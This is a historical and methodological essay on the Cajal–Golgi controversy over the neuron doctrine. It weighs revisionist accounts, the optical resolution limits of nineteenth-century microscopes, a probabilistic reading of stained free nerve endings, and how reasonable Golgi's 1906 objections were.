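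Golgi became the villain of the story because of the events in Stockholm in 1906. By then he and Cajal had been rival candidates for the Nobel Prize for years. Barbara (2009), in *La controverse Cajal—Golgi*, reports that Kölliker, Retzius and others had nominated Golgi since 1901, the year of the first Nobel Prizes. Retzius then began to rank Cajal first and eventually nominated only him. In 1906 Emil Holmgren, another of Cajal's supporters, wrote an important report on the two men and concluded that Cajal surpassed Golgi in authority and importance. The vote on 25 October nevertheless went to both, the first time the prize in medicine was shared.

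Cajal did not enjoy sharing the Nobel Prize with Golgi. The magazine Merion West quotes him calling the pairing a "cruel irony of fate". Bock reproduces the passage of the autobiography in which Cajal accused Golgi of a display of pride and self-worship that made a deplorable impression on the audience. According to Cajal, Golgi did not mention even in passing the almost innumerable works that had appeared since his own great study. This is untrue, because Golgi translated Waldeyer's 1891 definition in his lecture and discussed Apáthy's later results on worms, though Cajal could fairly have complained that Golgi dismissed the new work.

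Jones thinks the habit of seeing Golgi and Cajal as contemporaries at war comes from Cajal's autobiography and later writings, and that Golgi's "most unfortunate" Nobel lecture made it worse. He points out that their careers in this field did not overlap. Golgi had essentially finished his work on the organization of the nervous system by 1883, when he turned mainly to malaria, and Cajal began his in 1888. In their Nobel lectures, Golgi was defending conclusions more than twenty years old while Cajal was describing the previous year's experiments, so Cajal was bound to look better to anyone who starts from the lectures, whatever the merits of the case.

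Bock describes how fourteen American neuroanatomists founded the Cajal Club in April 1947, with a covenant that made reverence for Cajal its main aim. The club now has more than 500 members and held its 2006 meeting at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, a hundred years after Cajal's Nobel Prize. Articles marking the centenary also concentrated on Cajal, and Bock quotes one that announced the anniversary of his prize without mentioning that Golgi had shared it.

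The modern accounts are less independent of one another than one would expect from their number. DeFelipe writes that his 2025 article is largely based on his earlier publications, and he also co-wrote the other 2025 article. DeFelipe, De Carlos and Borrell work at the institute that holds Cajal's slides and papers, and all of them quote his autobiography at length. They know the material better than almost anyone, so there is reason to trust them on what Cajal did and saw, but they mostly repeat his side's testimony about how his opponents behaved.

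### Four revisionist theses

Criticism of the traditional history comes in four forms, which writers often run together:

- **(a)** The evidence of the time could not decide between the neuron doctrine and the reticular theory.
- **(b)** The opponents of the doctrine observed well and argued reasonably.
- **(c)** Historians have given the credit to the wrong people, or too much of it to Cajal.
- **(d)** The doctrine as stated is not true of nerve cells in general.

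Only (a) directly implies that anatomists accepted the doctrine too early. Thesis (d) could be true even if the anatomists of the 1890s reasoned perfectly, because a claim can have excellent evidence and later turn out to have exceptions. Thesis (b) could be true even if the other side had the better case. Thesis (c) is about who supplied the evidence, which doesn't by itself show how good the evidence was.

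### Who deserves the credit?

Bock's main thesis is that the emphasis on Cajal has drawn attention away from His, Forel and Nansen, and before them Schäfer, who all denied the network or reported separate nerve cells before Cajal published. He cites a 1998 review by Edwards and Huntford that called His, Forel and Nansen co-founders of the modern view of the nervous system. Nansen's reputation has recovered only recently. A 1987 symposium in Bergen reprinted his monograph.

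*Foundations of the neuron doctrine* (Shepherd, 1991) had already brought more scientists into the history. Gordon Shepherd, a neuroscientist at Yale, goes back to the original papers in the book. The publisher's description calls Cajal the doctrine's main architect but lists Kölliker, Sigmund Freud, His, Forel, Nansen and Retzius among those who supplied its evidence. Shepherd gives a chapter to Freud, who studied nerve cells before he invented psychoanalysis.

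Cajal was not solely, or even chiefly, responsible for this. In the passage of his Nobel lecture that Thomson reproduces, he spoke of "the neuronal doctrine of His and of Forel". Defenders of his priority, including De Carlos and Borrell, reply that His, Forel and Nansen only suggested the individuality of the neuron and never demonstrated it. Cajal had said the same of His and Forel. The reply has some force, but it depends on counting only the tracing of an axon to its last branches as a demonstration.

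Jones instead shifts credit towards Golgi. He names three findings that Cajal built on: the collaterals of the axon, the free endings of the dendrites, and the recurrence of standard forms of nerve cell in the same region of different animals and even different species. Jones finds the third implicit in Cajal's writings. Cajal acknowledged the debt in print from his first papers onwards, even while he disparaged Golgi's network. An earlier essay, *Neuroanatomy* (2007), also stresses how much Cajal depended on Golgi's work, and how much he achieved by modifying the stain.

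Jones calls Golgi's network theory an "outmoded view" and blames it for a specific error. Cajal saw axons ending in baskets around the Purkinje cells, but Golgi believed that these axons went into the network and that the network supplied the fibres of the white matter. Cajal reasoned that signals from the axons could leave only through the Purkinje cells' own axons. According to Jones, this was one of the observations that led Cajal to think in terms of contact between cells and activity that flows from one to the next. Golgi's theory kept him from drawing that conclusion.

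Even careful revisionists make mistakes about credit. For example, Jones writes that Nansen did not publish his results with the black reaction, but Nansen published them in a monograph that Bock quotes (p. 146).

The two corrections have opposite implications for whether the doctrine was justified. If His, Forel and Nansen had reached similar views from different material, the doctrine never rested on Cajal's slides alone, so Bock's sharing of the credit makes its acceptance look better founded than the heroic account does. Jones's correction makes it look less so, because much of the detailed evidence came from one stain and shared whatever faults that stain had.

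### Did the opponents observe and argue well?

Bock accepts thesis (b) only for the first reticularists. He writes that Gerlach and his contemporaries were not "being irrational", because they reported what they saw with the stains of their time. He has little sympathy for the Golgi of 1906. He thinks Golgi had not kept up with the field and, despite the free endings in some of his own drawings, was defending a theory that was most probably wrong.

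Barbara goes further and denies that the clash of 1906 was merely an old man's insult to a more successful man. Younger scientists were also challenging the doctrine, and some universities went on teaching a German version of the reticular theory for decades. Barbara holds Cajal partly responsible for this, because Cajal had left some doubt about whether the doctrine fitted certain nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, especially those supplying the smooth muscle of the gut. Researchers in Paris were still working on that case in the 1940s and 1950s.

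Barbara's more important argument concerns claim 5, that the nerve cell is a unit of function. He writes that in 1906 the neuron was an anatomical unit but not yet an established functional one. Physiologists accepted the anatomy but continued into the 1930s to explain nervous activity by interactions among networks of fibres. Albert Dastre, professor of physiology at the Sorbonne, reportedly exclaimed that the neuron "has taught us nothing". On Barbara's account, the neuron became central to physiology only gradually, through the work of Sherrington and Edgar Adrian in the 1920s and 1930s. Barbara does not say so himself, but if his chronology is right, Golgi seems to have been attacking the least supported part of the doctrine in 1906, and the many anatomists who accepted claim 5 along with the rest were going beyond their evidence.

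Guillery also complained that a survey of neuroscience published in 2000 by Thomas Albright and others had wrongly classed a number of early anatomists, including Otto Deiters, as reticularists. He had a personal interest, since Deiters was his great-grandfather's brother, as Guillery mentions in his autobiography. But the complaint matters because the traditional history depends on Cajal having overturned a field united behind the network theory. Deiters could not see where the branches of his cells went, and he was not a reticularist who had to be converted. Despite the complaint, Barbara's article repeated the misclassification five years later, listing Deiters among the distinguished supporters of a reticular view.

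Guillery has also argued that electron micrographs confirmed some of what the reticularists Held and Leopold Auerbach had drawn. That would show that the two men observed well, but not that they interpreted their drawings correctly.

*Brain Structure and Function*, a review of brain chemistry, overstates the agreement between Golgi and Cajal when it calls their views "highly complementary, rather than markedly different". By the review's own description, Golgi thought that single neurons had no functional identity and Cajal thought that they were functionally independent units, and these claims cannot both be true. The mechanisms they had in mind may still be complementary, since brains could use both Golgi's signals, which spread through the tissue at large, and Cajal's, which pass at particular junctions.

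### Is the doctrine true of nerve cells in general?

The best-known revisionists mostly argue for thesis (d). In his 2007 essay, Guillery separates the doctrine from the cell theory and argues that many of the doctrine's additional claims can no longer be defended on present evidence. He recommends keeping the doctrine as a practical tool, especially for working out the long pathways of the brain, but not as "an accurate account of what nerve cells in general are really like". In an earlier review, he remarks that teachers of neuroscience now seldom use it. By contrast, López-Muñoz and colleagues, quoted in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, hold that no branch of neuroscience makes sense without individual neurons and synapses.

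Kruger (2006), in *Whither withered Golgi?*, made a similar case in the centenary year at a history meeting at Golgi's university in Pavia. Although he called for a revival in his title, he began by conceding that Cajal's side had "successfully refuted" Golgi's web of fibres. His examples are later discoveries that do not fit the textbook account of the neuron. Gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells, let groups of neurons fire together as if they were one. Some axons form synapses on other axons, some dendrites conduct signals outwards, and some signalling chemicals act away from the synapse. Supporting cells called glia also take part in processing. Most of these examples count against claims 5 and 6, about function and the direction of signals, more than against claim 2, that nerve cells do not fuse.

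Kruger adds that nobody could have recognized these features until recently. He doesn't apply the remark to the 1890s, but it follows that anatomists then cannot be blamed for overlooking them. In *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux*, published in *Science* in 2005, Bullock, Bennett and four other neuroscientists likewise present the rethinking of the doctrine as having begun after a century of use.

Shepherd's interest in (d) comes from his own research. His biographical entry in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* credits him and Wilfrid Rall with analysing and predicting synapses between dendrites in the part of the brain that handles smell. At such a synapse, a dendrite sends signals as well as receiving them, which violates the law of dynamic polarization. The entry also lists the presidency of the Cajal Club from 2008 to 2010 and an honorary degree from Pavia in 2006, so both camps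 evidently found his history acceptable.

### Did acceptance outrun the evidence?

There is little evidence that Shepherd held thesis (a), that anatomists accepted the doctrine before they had grounds to, although it is commonly attributed to both him and Guillery. His publisher says his book reviews the original evidence, spreads the credit and proposes revisions to the concept of the neuron. The publisher's description also says that electron microscopy in the 1950s "appeared to confirm" the doctrine before later studies revealed "unsuspected complexities", which is thesis (d). If nobody suspected the complexities in the 1950s, they can hardly have been a reason for doubt in 1891. The 2015 edition keeps the chapter sequence and adds commentaries by five other scholars, including DeFelipe and Golgi's biographer Paolo Mazzarello, but these additions don't make the book an argument for (a).

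Guillery wanted to show on what basis the doctrine won. He stressed that the microscopes of the period were working at their limit, and he described the doctrine as a "powerful analytical tool". Together, these points suggest that the doctrine could have succeeded without proof. Anatomists may have adopted it because it helped them trace pathways, even though they couldn't see the structure of the junctions. Tracing a pathway mostly requires knowing where the fibres run, and a fibre can follow the same route whether it touches its target or fuses with it. On this reading, the doctrine's usefulness was weak evidence for claim 2. But this is an inference from what Guillery wrote, and it doesn't show that he thought the neuronists were unjustified.

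Among historians of science, Olaf Breidbach, who tested the old staining methods himself, comes closest to (a). The table gives the others' positions. A dash means the thesis plays no clear part in the author's argument.

| Author | (a) Evidence could not decide | (b) Opponents observed and argued well | (c) Credit misassigned | (d) Doctrine not generally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bock | Only for the stains used before 1873 | Yes for Gerlach, no for Golgi in 1906 | Yes: too little for Schäfer, His, Forel and Nansen | No: "fully vindicated" |
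| Shepherd | — | — | Yes: many contributors | Yes |
| Jones | — | Golgi observed well, but his theory misled him | Yes: too little for Golgi | — |
| Barbara | Implied for claim 5 | Yes | In passing, for Schäfer | — |
| Guillery | Implied for claim 2 | Yes, for some early anatomists and for Held | — | Yes |
| Kruger | — | — | — | Yes |
| Bullock and colleagues | — | — | — | Yes |

Golgi, an interested party, was the earliest advocate of something like (a). In his Nobel lecture he remarked that no clinician could think himself up to date unless he accepted the doctrine's ideas "like articles of faith". Cajal had taken the opposite position from the start. In an 1889 passage quoted by García-Lorenzo and colleagues, he wrote that he had never been able to see a single mesh of Golgi's network in the brain, the spinal cord or the retina. He concluded that nerve cells are never fused and called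 this the only opinion in harmony with the facts. That conclusion is sound only if his preparations would have shown any fusion that existed.

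## Could a light microscope show whether nerve cells touch or fuse?

Cajal's preparations could not have shown every fusion between nerve cells. The gap between two cells at a junction is about ten times too narrow for a light microscope to resolve, and a bridge across it could be just as small. Cajal therefore had to infer separation from the places where stained branches stopped. The strength of that inference depends mostly on how the black reaction behaves where two cells have fused, which nobody knew.

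### The resolution limit

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so the image of a single point is a small blurred disc. When two points lie close together, their discs merge and the observer sees one object. Ernst Abbe, who directed research at the Zeiss company, worked out how close is too close. *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* counts his formula for the limit among his most important contributions. In its usual form it is:

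d = λ / (2NA)

Here d is the smallest separation the microscope can resolve, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture of the objective, the lens nearest the specimen. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the objective collects. It equals the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens, multiplied by the sine of half the cone's angle. According to the optics vendor fiberoptics4sale, the formula holds when the condenser (the lens that lights the specimen) has the same aperture as the objective. With a narrower condenser, d is larger.

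For green light of 550 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.4, close to the best that oil-immersion lenses reach even now, the resolution limit is 550 / 2.8, or about 196 nanometres. The gap at a synapse, which electron microscopists measured in the 1950s, is about 20 nanometres.

Cajal's lens was probably a little worse. In 1885 the provincial government of Zaragoza rewarded his work on a cholera epidemic with a Zeiss microscope, which he felt made him as well equipped as any foreign researcher. He remembered its finest objective as a "1.18" for homogeneous immersion, in which oil with nearly the same refractive index as glass fills the space between slide and lens. If 1.18 was the aperture, the resolution limit was 233 nanometres. But makers also labelled objectives by focal length in fractions of an inch, so the figure may be a misprint for 1/18, in which case the aperture was probably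 nearer 1.25, the value fiberoptics4sale gives for early lenses of this kind.

| Objective | Numerical aperture | Limit in green light | Compared with a 20 nm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-power lens before homogeneous immersion | 0.65 | 423 nm | 21 times |
| Cajal's lens, if "1.18" was its aperture | 1.18 | 233 nm | 12 times |
| Early homogeneous immersion | 1.25 | 220 nm | 11 times |
| Very good oil immersion | 1.4 | 196 nm | 10 times |

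*The Histological Slides and Drawings of Cajal* (2012) reports that Cajal left his institute a Zeiss microscope and a Leitz in 1931. A later objective could have improved his resolution by a few tens of nanometres at most, because the numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the oil, which is about 1.5. Such a lens cannot resolve much below 180 nanometres in green light, and violet light helps only a little. To resolve 20 nanometres at an aperture of 1.4, he would have needed light with a wavelength of 56 nanometres, which is far into the ultraviolet and doesn't pass through glass.

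Golgi had no better chance than Cajal of seeing the gap. Bentivoglio and colleagues report in *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi* that his laboratory bought two state-of-the-art Hartnack microscopes in 1876 and 1877, a Zeiss in 1880 and a Koritska in 1887. Better lenses therefore don't explain why Golgi saw a network and Cajal did not.

Resolution is also worse in depth than across the field of view. A common estimate of the depth in focus is the wavelength times the refractive index, divided by the square of the aperture. At an aperture of 1.25 in oil, that is about 530 nanometres. Two branches that cross at slightly different depths can therefore look joined. This may explain the mistake DeFelipe sees in Dogiel's drawing of two joined retinal cells, since a drawing traced with a camera lucida reproduces any error in the flat image.

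The thick slices that made the black reaction so useful also made fine detail in the deeper branches harder to resolve. High-aperture objectives focus only a fraction of a millimetre in front of the lens, and the cover slip takes up much of that distance. In a slice 0.2 millimetres thick, Cajal probably had to follow some of the deeper branches with weaker lenses, whose resolution limit was 400 nanometres or more.

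### Why a better stain could not remove the limit

A stain changes how dark each point in the specimen is, but the width of the blurred disc that each point forms in the image depends on the light and the lens. A darker stain therefore gives a darker disc of the same width. Modern fluorescence microscopes get round this limit by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times, but no such technique existed in the 1890s.

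A reasonable objection is that observers can often see things they can't resolve. A black thread 50 nanometres wide is visible on a clear background, although it looks about 200 nanometres wide. Similarly, a clear slit of 20 nanometres between two perfectly black surfaces would let some light through, and a sharp-eyed observer might notice a streak at perhaps a tenth of full brightness.

A slit between two cells would be visible only if both surfaces were opaque and the slit ran straight along the line of sight. Even then, a thin place in the silver deposit would look the same. More importantly, the black reaction rarely stained both cells at a junction, because it fills only a few cells. At most junctions where Cajal saw an axon end, the axon was black and the cell it rested on was clear or visible only in outline, so there was no second black edge to reveal a slit.

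The same limit applied to reticularists, who could not rule out a gap of 20 or even 100 nanometres between two black branches that seemed to run together. Neither seeing a join nor failing to see one directly settled claim 2 (contact without fusion).

### What a free ending shows

Microscopists could see where a black branch stopped. In a passage from the French edition of his large textbook, which DeFelipe quotes, Cajal wrote that under Golgi's method the microscope becomes a scalpel and it was "no longer necessary to interpret" the findings to verify the many branches of the cell. For the branches themselves this was fair. The ends of the axon still needed interpreting, because a black branch can stop for at least four reasons:

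- the branch ends there
- it passes out of the slice
- the stain gave out partway along it
- it joins another cell, and the stain does not cross the join.

A careful anatomist can focus up and down and examine the next slice to check whether a branch leaves the first one. Repeating the stain on more tissue helps identify places where it stopped by chance. It's much harder to rule out the possibility that the stain always stops at a join.

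An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the stain crosses the join between fused cells. Suppose an anatomist starts out thinking that nerve cells are equally likely to be separate or fused. If they are separate, a branch will show a free end with probability 0.95, rather than 1, because it will sometimes overlap another branch and seem to continue. If they are fused, the probability is 0.1 if the stain crosses the join and 0.8 if it stops there.

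If separation and fusion are equally likely at the start, the probability of separation after one free ending is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If the stain crosses, that is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.1), or about 90%. If it stops, it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%, barely above the initial 50%. An anatomist who has no idea whether the stain crosses or stops should average the two probabilities for fused cells.

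| Behaviour of the stain at a fused junction | Free end if separate | Free end if fused | Probability of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses | 0.95 | 0.1 | 90% |
| It stops | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% |
| Either, with equal chance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 68% |

The best argument that the first row applied in the 1890s is that the black reaction fills a cell into its finest twigs. If silver chromate can form along the whole of a branch less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, it is hard to see why it should stop where the substance of two cells is continuous. The fact that the reaction picks out single cells does not settle which row applied. A stain that crossed joins in a continuous network should have blackened whole patches of tissue, so single black cells could mean that the cells were separate, but they could also mean that the cells were fused and the stain stopped at each join.

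One objection to the first row is that the stain was known to stop at places that were not cell boundaries. Fibres with a fatty sheath mostly failed to take it, which is why Cajal turned to young animals. Nobody could explain why the reaction filled one cell and not the next, so nobody could predict what it would do where two cells joined. Researchers later found that horizontal cells, a type of nerve cell in the retina, communicate through channels called gap junctions, yet Golgi's method shows these cells one at a time. This shows that a clean black outline can hide a connection, but it doesn't prove that the stain would have stopped at the fusions the reticularists had in mind, which would have been much wider than gap junctions.

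An anatomist could in principle apply the black reaction to tissue whose cells were known to be fused and count how often the stain crossed from one cell to the next. But he would need some way other than staining to know that the cells were fused, and the result might not hold for the finest branches of an axon.

### Why more slides did not help much

Cajal, Kölliker, van Gehuchten and Retzius repeatedly saw free endings. Whether this was better evidence for separate nerve cells than a single good slide depends on what could have gone wrong with that slide.

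In the second row of the table, one free ending is weak evidence, multiplying the odds of separation by only about 1.19. Ten independent endings would multiply the odds by about 5.6, raising the probability of separation from 54% after the first ending to 85% after the tenth. But if the ends look free because of some chemical property of silver chromate, they are not independent. The same property would make all ten look free, so the probability would stay at 54% however many endings the anatomist examined.

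Counting free ends with one stain can support the view that nerve cells are separate only up to a limit, because the stain might always stop where fused cells join and so produce free ends anyway. Let s be the probability that it does this if the cells are fused. Someone who starts from even odds can then reach a probability of at most 1 / (1 + s) that the cells are separate, which is 67% if s is 0.5. A second stain that works in a quite different way can raise this limit. If its chance of having the same fault is also 0.5, and independent of the first, the chance that both have it is 0.25 and the limit becomes 80%. One good series with a new stain could therefore raise that probability more than any number of additional slides with the old one.

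Cajal also had a second stain, Ehrlich's methylene blue. In his Nobel lecture, in a passage that Thomson reproduces, he complained that impatient people avoided both Golgi's and Ehrlich's methods because neither lends itself to improvisation. He seems to have relied much more on Golgi's. *Dendritic Spines and Development* counts 4,529 slides by Cajal in the museum that holds them, including 809 Golgi preparations and 109 stained with methylene blue. Because these are the surviving slides from a long career, the ratio is only a rough guide to what he looked at around 1890. The methylene blue slides were also too poorly preserved for that study to use, so this part of his case is hard to recheck.

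Researchers who used methylene blue also disagreed. Dogiel, one of its leading users, drew bridges between cells. He was probably wrong, but his case shows that the second stain also needed interpreting, so Cajal could not simply add its results to those from the first.

Repetition was still useful because it ruled out many faults that differ from slide to slide, such as a badly hardened block, a torn branch or something the observer imagined. Cajal argued that dendritic spines were real because they appeared consistently. This ruled out silver deposits that form at random, but not deposits that form in the same place every time.

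### The pattern of the endings

Cajal's strongest reply to all this was that the free endings followed a pattern. In one region after another, he found the last branches of the axon at the same kinds of place, although their forms varied by region. DeFelipe notes that he sorted the contacts into two main types, those on the cell body and those on the dendrites. If the stain had simply given out at random, black ends would have appeared anywhere along the branches, including in places with no other cell nearby. Random failure would hardly have produced a basket of endings around the body of a Purkinje cell and other endings climbing along the same cell's dendrites.

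These patterns were easier to see in young tissue, but studying young tissue left open what happens later in life. Cajal could partly answer that objection because the baskets did not disappear with age. DeFelipe reproduces a photograph of one of Cajal's preparations from the cerebellum of an adult bird, showing a Purkinje cell and a basket.

How much the pattern proves against network theory depends on which version of the theory is being tested, because Golgi's and Held's versions put the fusions in different places and so predict different images under the microscope.

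| Fate of the last axon branches | Picture if the stain crosses a join | Picture if the stain stops at a join |
|---|---|---|
| They end on another cell without fusing (Cajal) | Free ends on cell bodies and dendrites | Free ends on cell bodies and dendrites |
| They enter a network of other axon branches (Golgi) | Black branches that run on into one another | Ends scattered through the grey matter |
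| They fuse with the cell they rest on (Held) | The target cell turns black as well | Free ends on cell bodies and dendrites |

Golgi's network fits Cajal's slides badly, however the stain behaves. If the axon branches only pass the Purkinje cell on their way into a network below, nothing at the cell's surface would make the stain stop, and the baskets would be a strange coincidence. Golgi could defend his network only by denying that the branches ended there, which he did. But by the mid-1890s, several others who used his stain disagreed with him about what it showed.

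In Held's version, the tip of the axon fuses with the cell it rests on. If the stain stops at the join, the slide will look exactly as it would if Cajal were right. With the invented numbers, the pattern of endings made anatomists about 90% sure that Golgi's network was wrong, but not much more than 54% sure that Held's kind of fusion was wrong. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* credits Held with identifying the calyx synapse, a junction in the hearing pathway where the axon ending is so large that it wraps around much of the cell. He could see the ending very well, but the boundary between it and the cell was still only about 20 nanometres wide.

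Cajal's slides were thus good evidence against the particular network that most of his opponents believed in around 1890. He also concluded from the same slides that nerve cells never fuse, but they were much weaker evidence for that general claim.

### Breidbach repeats the old methods

Most writers on the dispute compare what the anatomists published, but Olaf Breidbach repeated the staining procedures of the late nineteenth century in the laboratory. He published the results in 1996 in an article that CSlide's *Olaf Breidbach* lists as *The Controversy over Stain Technologies*. His work is valuable because, as Guillery remarked, the artefacts in the old literature remain mysterious unless one repeats the staining recipes. Guillery knew that literature well but had not repeated the recipes himself.

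Breidbach asked how far the procedures had produced the two theories. He divided the anatomists into those who favoured separate cells and those who favoured a syncytium, a tissue in which the cells have fused. He found that the two interpretations arose from different techniques, which gave conflicting pictures of the same tissue. On this account, either side could have reached its conclusion without being careless. Breidbach concluded that neuroanatomy could not resolve the controversy on its own until the electron microscope arrived in the 1950s, and that before then it had failed to provide a proper basis for interpreting how nervous tissue works.

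The techniques could conflict in this way because they show different parts of the cell. The black reaction fills whole cells and shows their outlines, so it draws attention to where a cell stops. Stains for neurofibrils colour threads inside the cells and leave the outlines faint, so an observer can follow a thread across a boundary without noticing the boundary. Each side had grounds to call the other's stain incomplete. Cajal said in Stockholm that his opponents' allegations rested on methods "showing far less" than those behind the neuron doctrine. A reticularist could have answered that the black reaction shows no fibrils at all. Slides made with either stain can't show which one leaves out the important part.

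Breidbach's explanation fits the dispute around 1900 better than its beginning. Cajal and Golgi used the same stain and still disagreed, so conflicting techniques can't be the main reason for their quarrel, although Cajal's changes to the procedure and his use of young animals account for some of it. The explanation does fit later opponents such as Apáthy and Bethe, whose case depended on stains that Cajal thought inadequate.

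His conclusion about the 1950s is right about claim 2 in its strict form. No lenses and stains available in 1900 could have shown a gap of 20 nanometres at any junction, let alone at every one. The optical limit alone establishes that. But evidence that could not resolve the gap could still make one view a good deal more probable than another. Evidence from Golgi's own stain refuted Gerlach's net of dendrites in the 1870s and 1880s. Free endings at regular places counted heavily against Golgi's network of axons. With only an ordinary microscope, Cajal disproved the connection Bethe had claimed between the surface net and the inner fibrils. Anatomists could rule out network theories one at a time, as long as the proposed fusions were large enough to see.

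The electron microscope is an anatomist's instrument too, so what Breidbach describes is a limit on light microscopy, which better anatomy eventually overcame.

The main limit of Breidbach's conclusion is that it covers only anatomy. Besides stained slices of adult brain, anatomists of the 1890s had observations of how nerve fibres grow in the embryo and how far degeneration spreads after an injury. Neither observation requires seeing a gap of 20 nanometres.

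## Were Golgi's objections reasonable?

Golgi ended his Nobel lecture by saying that none of the arguments for the independence of the neuron "will stand examination". Those arguments could be inadequate even if the diffuse nervous network he proposed did not exist. Several of his objections were sound in 1906. His evidence for the network was much weaker than these objections, and it did not meet the standard he applied to other people's theories.

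### Separate in the embryo, separate in the adult?

The main evidence for claim 3 (each nerve cell develops from one embryonic cell) was Wilhelm His's finding that young nerve cells in the embryo are separate and grow their own fibres. Golgi replied that this finding rested on ordinary stains, which missed a great deal. With the black reaction, an anatomist could follow a fibre in a chick embryo on the fourth day of incubation from its cell body, out of the spinal cord, to the tissue that would become muscle. Golgi argued that people believed the cells were independent only because they could not prove any closer connection.

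Golgi was right that failing to see a connection under a poor stain is weak evidence that there is none. But in his own example, the better stain had revealed a single cell with a single long fibre, as claim 3 predicts. Cajal also studied embryos with the black reaction. According to De Carlos and Borrell, he saw that a nerve cell sends out its axon first and its dendrites and collaterals later, and that it stays distinct until it reaches its target.

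Golgi's next point was stronger. He said that even if nerve cells start out separate, nobody could show that they stay separate. This is correct, so claim 2 (nerve cells meet by contact and do not fuse) cannot be inferred from claim 3. The neuronists needed evidence from adult tissue for claim 2, whatever they found in embryos.

Golgi was less convincing about regeneration. He accepted his colleague Perroncito's evidence that new fibres grow out of old ones, but denied that this showed each fibre belongs to one cell. He argued that collaterals connect the fibres inside the brain and spinal cord, making it unclear which cell a fibre belongs to. This argument works only if collaterals really join fibres together, which he assumed but needed to prove.

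He also declined to use arguments that would have helped him. Two Italian researchers had claimed that a nerve cell forms from several embryonic cells, but Golgi called their data hardly conclusive. He would not rely on the chain theory either, or on a claim that fibres arise on their own and cells absorb them later.

### The objection Golgi did not make

Golgi fairly described why people had come to believe claim 1 (the nerve cell is one anatomical unit) and claim 2. In the silver preparations, an observer could follow a cell's branches a long way without detecting any fusion, and every cell had a single axon. He said he could easily see how the idea of cellular unity had "imposed itself".

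Golgi said that claims 1 and 2 were false because he had seen the network, so his objection to them depends entirely on whether the network was real. He did not make his best reply, which was that the black reaction might always stop where two cells join. Nobody at the time could have refuted that.

Golgi was also in a weak position to make the better objection, that the stain might stop at a join between axons. His case against Gerlach relied on the same stain to show that dendrites end freely. If it could stop at a join between axons, it could also stop at one between dendrites.

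Golgi was more careful about neurofibrils. New stains were producing beautiful but inconsistent pictures of them. He quoted a researcher, Jäderholm, who thought the nets that some stains showed inside cells were artefacts of clumping. Golgi concluded that nobody could yet use the inner structure of the cell as evidence for or against the neuron doctrine. This was a reasonable position in 1906, and he held to it even though Apáthy's results would have helped his case.

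### Nutrition and degeneration

Neuronists supported claim 4 (the nerve cell is a unit of nutrition) with Waller's law, which the physiologist Augustus Waller drew from his experiments on cut nerves around 1850. When a nerve fibre is cut, the part separated from the cell body dies and the part still attached survives. Golgi called the proof based on this law "completely worthless". He asked what justified applying it to the unity of the cell, and said that such degeneration reflected a general effect on whole territories of the nervous system. He also denied that the law was evidence against connections through his network.

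Golgi's objection about the network was reasonable. Waller's law describes what happens along a fibre, and a cell could keep its own fibre alive while fusing with its neighbours at the tips. So claim 4 can be true even if claim 2 is false. But "completely worthless" is too strong. If the far end of a fibre had fused with other living cells, they might have kept it alive, so its death is some evidence against fusion. A general effect on a territory also doesn't explain why the damage stops at the boundary of the neuron, as Sherrington noted in the same year.

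Golgi's views on dendrites fit badly with this objection. He thought they carried nourishment to the cell body. He had seen dendrites attached to blood vessels, and he had other evidence too. Most of the giant nerve cells of the anglerfish have no dendrites, and blood vessels push into their cell bodies. In a patient with chorea, a disease that causes involuntary movements, he had found calcium deposits more often in the outermost dendrites of the Purkinje cells than in the thicker branches or the cell body. Another researcher, Monti, blocked small vessels in the brain and found that the damage began at the tips of the dendrites pointing towards the blocked vessel.

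These are real observations, but they don't show that dendrites feed the cell. In Monti's experiment, the tips nearest the blocked vessel would be damaged first whatever their function. And if dendrites do feed the cell body, they form one nutritional system with it, which is close to claim 4.

### Dynamic polarization

Golgi objected that claim 6 (signals enter by the dendrites and leave by the axon) escaped "any kind of direct physiological analysis". Cajal had inferred it from anatomy.

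Cajal had also saved the law by classifying the outer arm of the T-shaped sensory cells as a dendrite. Golgi refused to accept this, although he thought the arm's axon-like fatty sheath was secondary and merely went with the length of the fibre. His refusal was fair. If an anatomist calls a branch a dendrite because it carries signals inwards, it is true by definition that dendrites carry signals inwards.

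Golgi also attacked Cajal's later view that the signal crosses directly from one arm of the T to the other. He said that the fibres in both arms bend towards the cell body and that no direct path between the arms was visible. If correct, this objection counts only against the revised law, because the original version required the signal to pass through the cell body.

His other argument was that some dendrites run to the surface of the brain and even into the membranes around it, where he thought they could hardly receive nerve signals. Other anatomists thought dendritic spines received signals, but he gave the spines little weight because he had seen similar projections on axons and glia. Bentivoglio and colleagues think the projections he saw on axons were probably varicosities (small swellings). Cajal had checked where spines occur and found them on dendrites but not on cell bodies.

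Cajal also had a good argument that dendrites take part in conduction. The last branches of many axons lie along the dendrites of other cells, so a signal that passes by contact must enter those cells through their dendrites. Golgi's examples could show at most that some dendrites also do something else. They gave him grounds to deny that the law was general, but not that it described the retina or the cerebellum.

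### Do nerve cells act singly or together?

Golgi cared most about claim 5, that the nerve cell is a unit of function. He held that nerve cells "act together", with groups of them exerting a combined effect through whole bundles of fibres.

Golgi's chosen example was the dentate gyrus, a strip of tissue in the hippocampus. Its small nerve cells send their dendrites towards the surface, and each sends one thin axon from its opposite side. The axon usually splits into very fine threads, and fibres from elsewhere split up in the same zone. This zone seemed to Golgi to be shared by the cells and the incoming fibres, so he concluded that the whole strip must act as a group.

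Golgi also appealed to research on which parts of the brain do what. Sharply bounded areas for each function, he said, would have given some indirect support to the idea that neurons function independently. But experiments had shown that the boundaries were imprecise and that other areas could take over after damage. His own anatomical findings fitted these results, because one fibre might connect through its collaterals with countless cells, some of them far apart. He did accept that most of the fibres from a given source ran to particular territories.

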